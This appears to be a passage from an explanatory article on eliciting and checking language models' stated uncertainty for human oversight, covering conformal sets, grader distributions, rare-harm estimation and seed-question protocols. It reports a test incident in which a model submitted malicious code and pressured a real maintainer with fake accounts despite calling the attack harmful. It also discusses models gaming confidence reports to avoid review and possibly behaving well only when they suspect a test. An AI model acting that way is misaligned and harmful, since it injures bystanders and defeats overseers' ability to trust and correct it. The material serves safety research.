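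This becomes a problem when an overseer combines answer sets with an escalation rule. If the rule sends only the unusual patients to a doctor, the sets she sees contain the right answer 58% of the time, not 90%. The overseer can correct this by choosing the escalation rule in advance and computing the threshold from only the seed questions that the rule would have escalated.

Open-ended questions need a different approach because nobody can list every possible answer. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) builds sets from a model's sampled answers and can add an entry called "Everything Else" for answers that haven't appeared. Without that entry, the sets can't contain the right answer for 90% of questions if the samples contain it for only 70%. But a set that includes "Everything Else" is of little use to a reviewer, so the method tries to add it as rarely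 as possible.

The method decides when "Everything Else" is needed by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the right answer is not among the samples. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the share of draws whose answer appeared exactly once. If 20 draws give appendicitis 12 times, a kidney stone five times and three other diagnoses once each, the estimate is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. The method keeps sampling while new draws reduce this figure quickly, then moves on to the next question. Noorani and colleagues tested the method on three open-ended tasks with two models. It needed "Everything Else" much less often than earlier methods at the same success rate.

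The estimate measures how likely the model is to give a new answer. A model that repeats the same mistake in every draw has an estimated missing mass of zero, so its set may omit "Everything Else" when the reviewer most needs that option. The seed questions correct for how common such mistakes are overall, but they can't show which new cases contain one.

A model can also express a set of answers as a single vaguer answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats "I don't know" as the set of all possible answers and looks for an answer between that and a single specific one. For example, when asked for the largest US city, a model that leans towards Los Angeles could answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York. The method groups sampled answers, starts with the most common group, adds the most similar groups and has a model describe the growing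 set. Seed questions determine how far the set has to grow.

With this method, a model with seven billion parameters gave more factually correct answers than GPT-4o on a difficult question set. This doesn't show that the smaller model knew more, because its answers were vaguer and so easier to get right. A vague answer can be enough for someone who only needs to rule something out, but a reviewer choosing between two treatments needs the list of alternatives.

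### Using a grader's whole distribution

Developers often have one model grade another's work, and they record only the grade it writes. Suppose a grader using a scale from 1 to 9 gives one reply a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. It gives another reply a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the average grades are 8.4 and 5.6, so an overseer would want to look at the second reply.

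Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the average of a model's grade distribution matches people's preferences better than its most likely grade. They had GPT-4o and three small models compare pairs of replies where the preferred reply was known. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons with the most likely grade. When GPT-4o graded each reply separately without writing out its reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on one test from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

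Nearly all of that improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. The average grade was higher for the better reply in 72% of those pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. Llama had ties in 35% of pairs, and the average broke 69% of them correctly, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. A grader's less likely grades therefore help detect small differences in quality, but there is little evidence that they correct clear mistakes.

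Written reasoning removes much of this information, as it does for other answers. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when the model explained itself first. When the models scored replies and Wang and colleagues took the average, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. But small models often needed the explanation when they chose directly between two replies, and one fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. Sampling several explanations and averaging their grades might keep the benefits of both, but would take more compute.

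The average grade is useful as long as better replies tend to get higher averages, even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. But if post-training has left a grader with 99% on one grade, the average will be almost the same as the most likely grade and will add little. These models are also old, so an overseer should repeat the comparison on a current grader before relying on the result.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

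A harmful reply with a probability of one in a million would appear about once a day in a service that answers a million questions daily. In testing, an overseer would need to sample about three million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The overseer needs the generation distribution here, because the harm depends on what the model writes rather than on what it believes.

Such outputs can be rare because few questions trigger them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in very small models that always give their most probable token. They estimated how often a random input would make a model output a particular token. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran the models on over four billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only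 65,536 times.

The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a changed distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Each draw x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the changed one. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 originally and 0.2 after the change. About 100 of 500 draws will then be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001. In 500 ordinary draws, the chance of seeing the reply at all would be 5%.

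Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the event, so Wu and Hilton also fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculated how often more extreme values should occur. This method was less accurate overall than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

A model may also give a harmful reply to a particular question only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling from an altered version of each model gave similar probability estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording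 a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

The percentages after 10,000 draws depend heavily on the program that judges which replies are harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get at least one harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The estimated probabilities are more useful than these percentages, but very low estimates also depend heavily on the judging program.

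Making an altered model requires access to the original's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead samples from the original model and devotes more of the sampling to partly written replies that look likely to lead to the rare event.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave when it answers many more questions than its developers tested. They measure each test question's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a given harmful behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and their method assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest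 of 10,000 questions would then have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.017.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest question, 72% of forecasts across all their settings were that close. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a likely problem, but not to certify that a model is safe. They also assumed that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, which won't hold if people adapt their requests to get around the model's refusals.

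An overseer comparing these methods must decide which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton used a score that gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 to one ten times too high, and an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the overseer set how much more heavily to penalise underestimates. The paper's own method often did best when both errors mattered equally, but a method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more. For a catastrophic harm, a method with a known upward bias may therefore be the better choice.

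### What a model reports and what it does

The main objection to relying on a model's reported alternatives is that training can reward the model for distorting them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose developers train a model with the Brier penalty described earlier and also give it a small bonus for each task it finishes without a human review. A human reviews the task when the model's stated confidence is below 0.8. If its true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.8 instead raises its average penalty by only (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01 points. Any bonus above 0.01 therefore gives the model a better average score for overstating its confidence.

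A model's answers to questions can also differ from its behaviour, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack caused no real-world harm.

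Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. From that point, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

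Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they had called the attack harmful. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

This is strong evidence that a model's answer about an action can't be used to estimate how likely it is to take that action, but weaker evidence that models hide their alternatives on purpose. The researchers asked whether the attack would do harm, not how likely the model was to carry it out, and a model could have answered both questions truthfully. The question may also have prompted reasoning about harm that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A stated distribution may therefore describe how a model behaves just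 after being questioned rather than how it behaves during a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which the goal of completing the task biases the conclusion. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the view that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model. They consider their evidence about the cause indirect because they had little information about the model's training.

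### Checking one method against another

An overseer can respond to this objection by comparing methods that fail for different reasons. In the AISI replay, this meant comparing what the model said with what it did. For ordinary questions, an overseer can compare the stated distribution with sampled answers. If a model states a 1% probability for an answer but gives it in 30% of draws, its report is wrong about its own behaviour. If it states 20% for an answer that never appears in the draws, the overseer can remove the top answer and see whether that alternative takes its place. An overseer with access to the internal numbers could also check with a probe.

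Combining methods can also improve the result, as it did when DINCO averaged a corrected stated confidence with the share of sampled answers. But the benefit depends on how independent the methods' errors are. Suppose two methods each miss an important alternative in 30% of cases. If the misses are independent, both miss it in 9% of cases. If a shared cause makes both miss it in 20% of cases and their other misses are independent, both miss it in about 21%, so the second method helps much less.

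Different methods are likely to share errors when they are all applied to the same model. If training has made the model repeat one wrong answer, that answer will dominate the output layer, the samples and the stated list. A model that consistently withheld an answer would leave it out of both its list and its samples. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, as it is with repeated samples. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because the reasoning comes from the same model.

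Behavioural tests are also harder to interpret if the model recognises them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models suspected that the scenario was a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement might be real, or the newer models might behave well mainly when they suspect a test.

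When two methods disagree, which one to trust depends on what the overseer wants to know. To predict what a model will do, an overseer should give more weight to its behaviour in realistic conditions. To judge whether an answer is correct, the best guide is how each method did on similar questions with known answers, since neither the model's behaviour nor its report is decisive.

### An elicitation protocol for models

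Expert elicitation has a procedure for people whose stated probabilities can't be accepted without checking, and most of it also applies to language models. The table shows how an overseer could apply each step and what evidence from models supports it.

| Step | How to apply it to a model | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Use seed questions from the same field | Choose recent cases with known outcomes that the model can't have seen in training | Tested. Conformal prediction and temperature scaling both rely on them. A model trained to state honest confidences was much better calibrated on its own kind of question than on others |
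| Score the alternatives as well as the top answer | Measure second-choice accuracy and the size of the sets needed for a 90% success rate | Partly tested. Second answers usually beat chance, but the comparison with the rate that the model's own probabilities implied is missing |
| Ask for alternatives before the model commits itself | Ask for a list before it gives an answer or starts the task | Partly tested. GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated when it answered first and gave its confidence afterwards |
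| Include an explicit residual | Add "None of the above" and check how often the right answer belongs there | Tested. GPT-4.1 was worse calibrated on open questions without it |
| Weight sources by measured performance | Set the weights for methods or models on some seed questions and test them on the rest | The evidence described earlier comes from human panels. DINCO combines its two sources with equal weights |

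In the AISI investigation, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into its task, although the evidence didn't support this. An overseer who asks for alternatives only at the end may therefore get a list that the work has already biased. For a long task, it would be better to record the alternatives at the start and ask again in a fresh conversation before any action that can't be undone.

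Some of these steps are much easier with models than with people. Cooke's 49 panels had about 12 seed questions each, because experts' time is expensive, but a model can answer thousands. Scoring the alternatives requires the larger number, because only questions the model gets wrong can test its second choice.

The seed questions should look like ordinary work and be mixed in with it, so that the model is less likely to treat them differently. The overseer should also check which outcomes the errors favor. An honest but poorly informed model should sometimes make mistakes that stop its task or trigger a review. If nearly all of a model's mistakes let it continue, or its stated confidences cluster just above the review threshold, something other than the evidence is probably influencing its reports.

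Performance weights may help less here than they did for Cooke's experts, because the answers that several methods get from one model are less independent than the judgments of separate people. A model from another developer would add more independent answers, though it may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. When a developer updates the model, the old weights no longer apply, and an overseer has to run the seed questions again.
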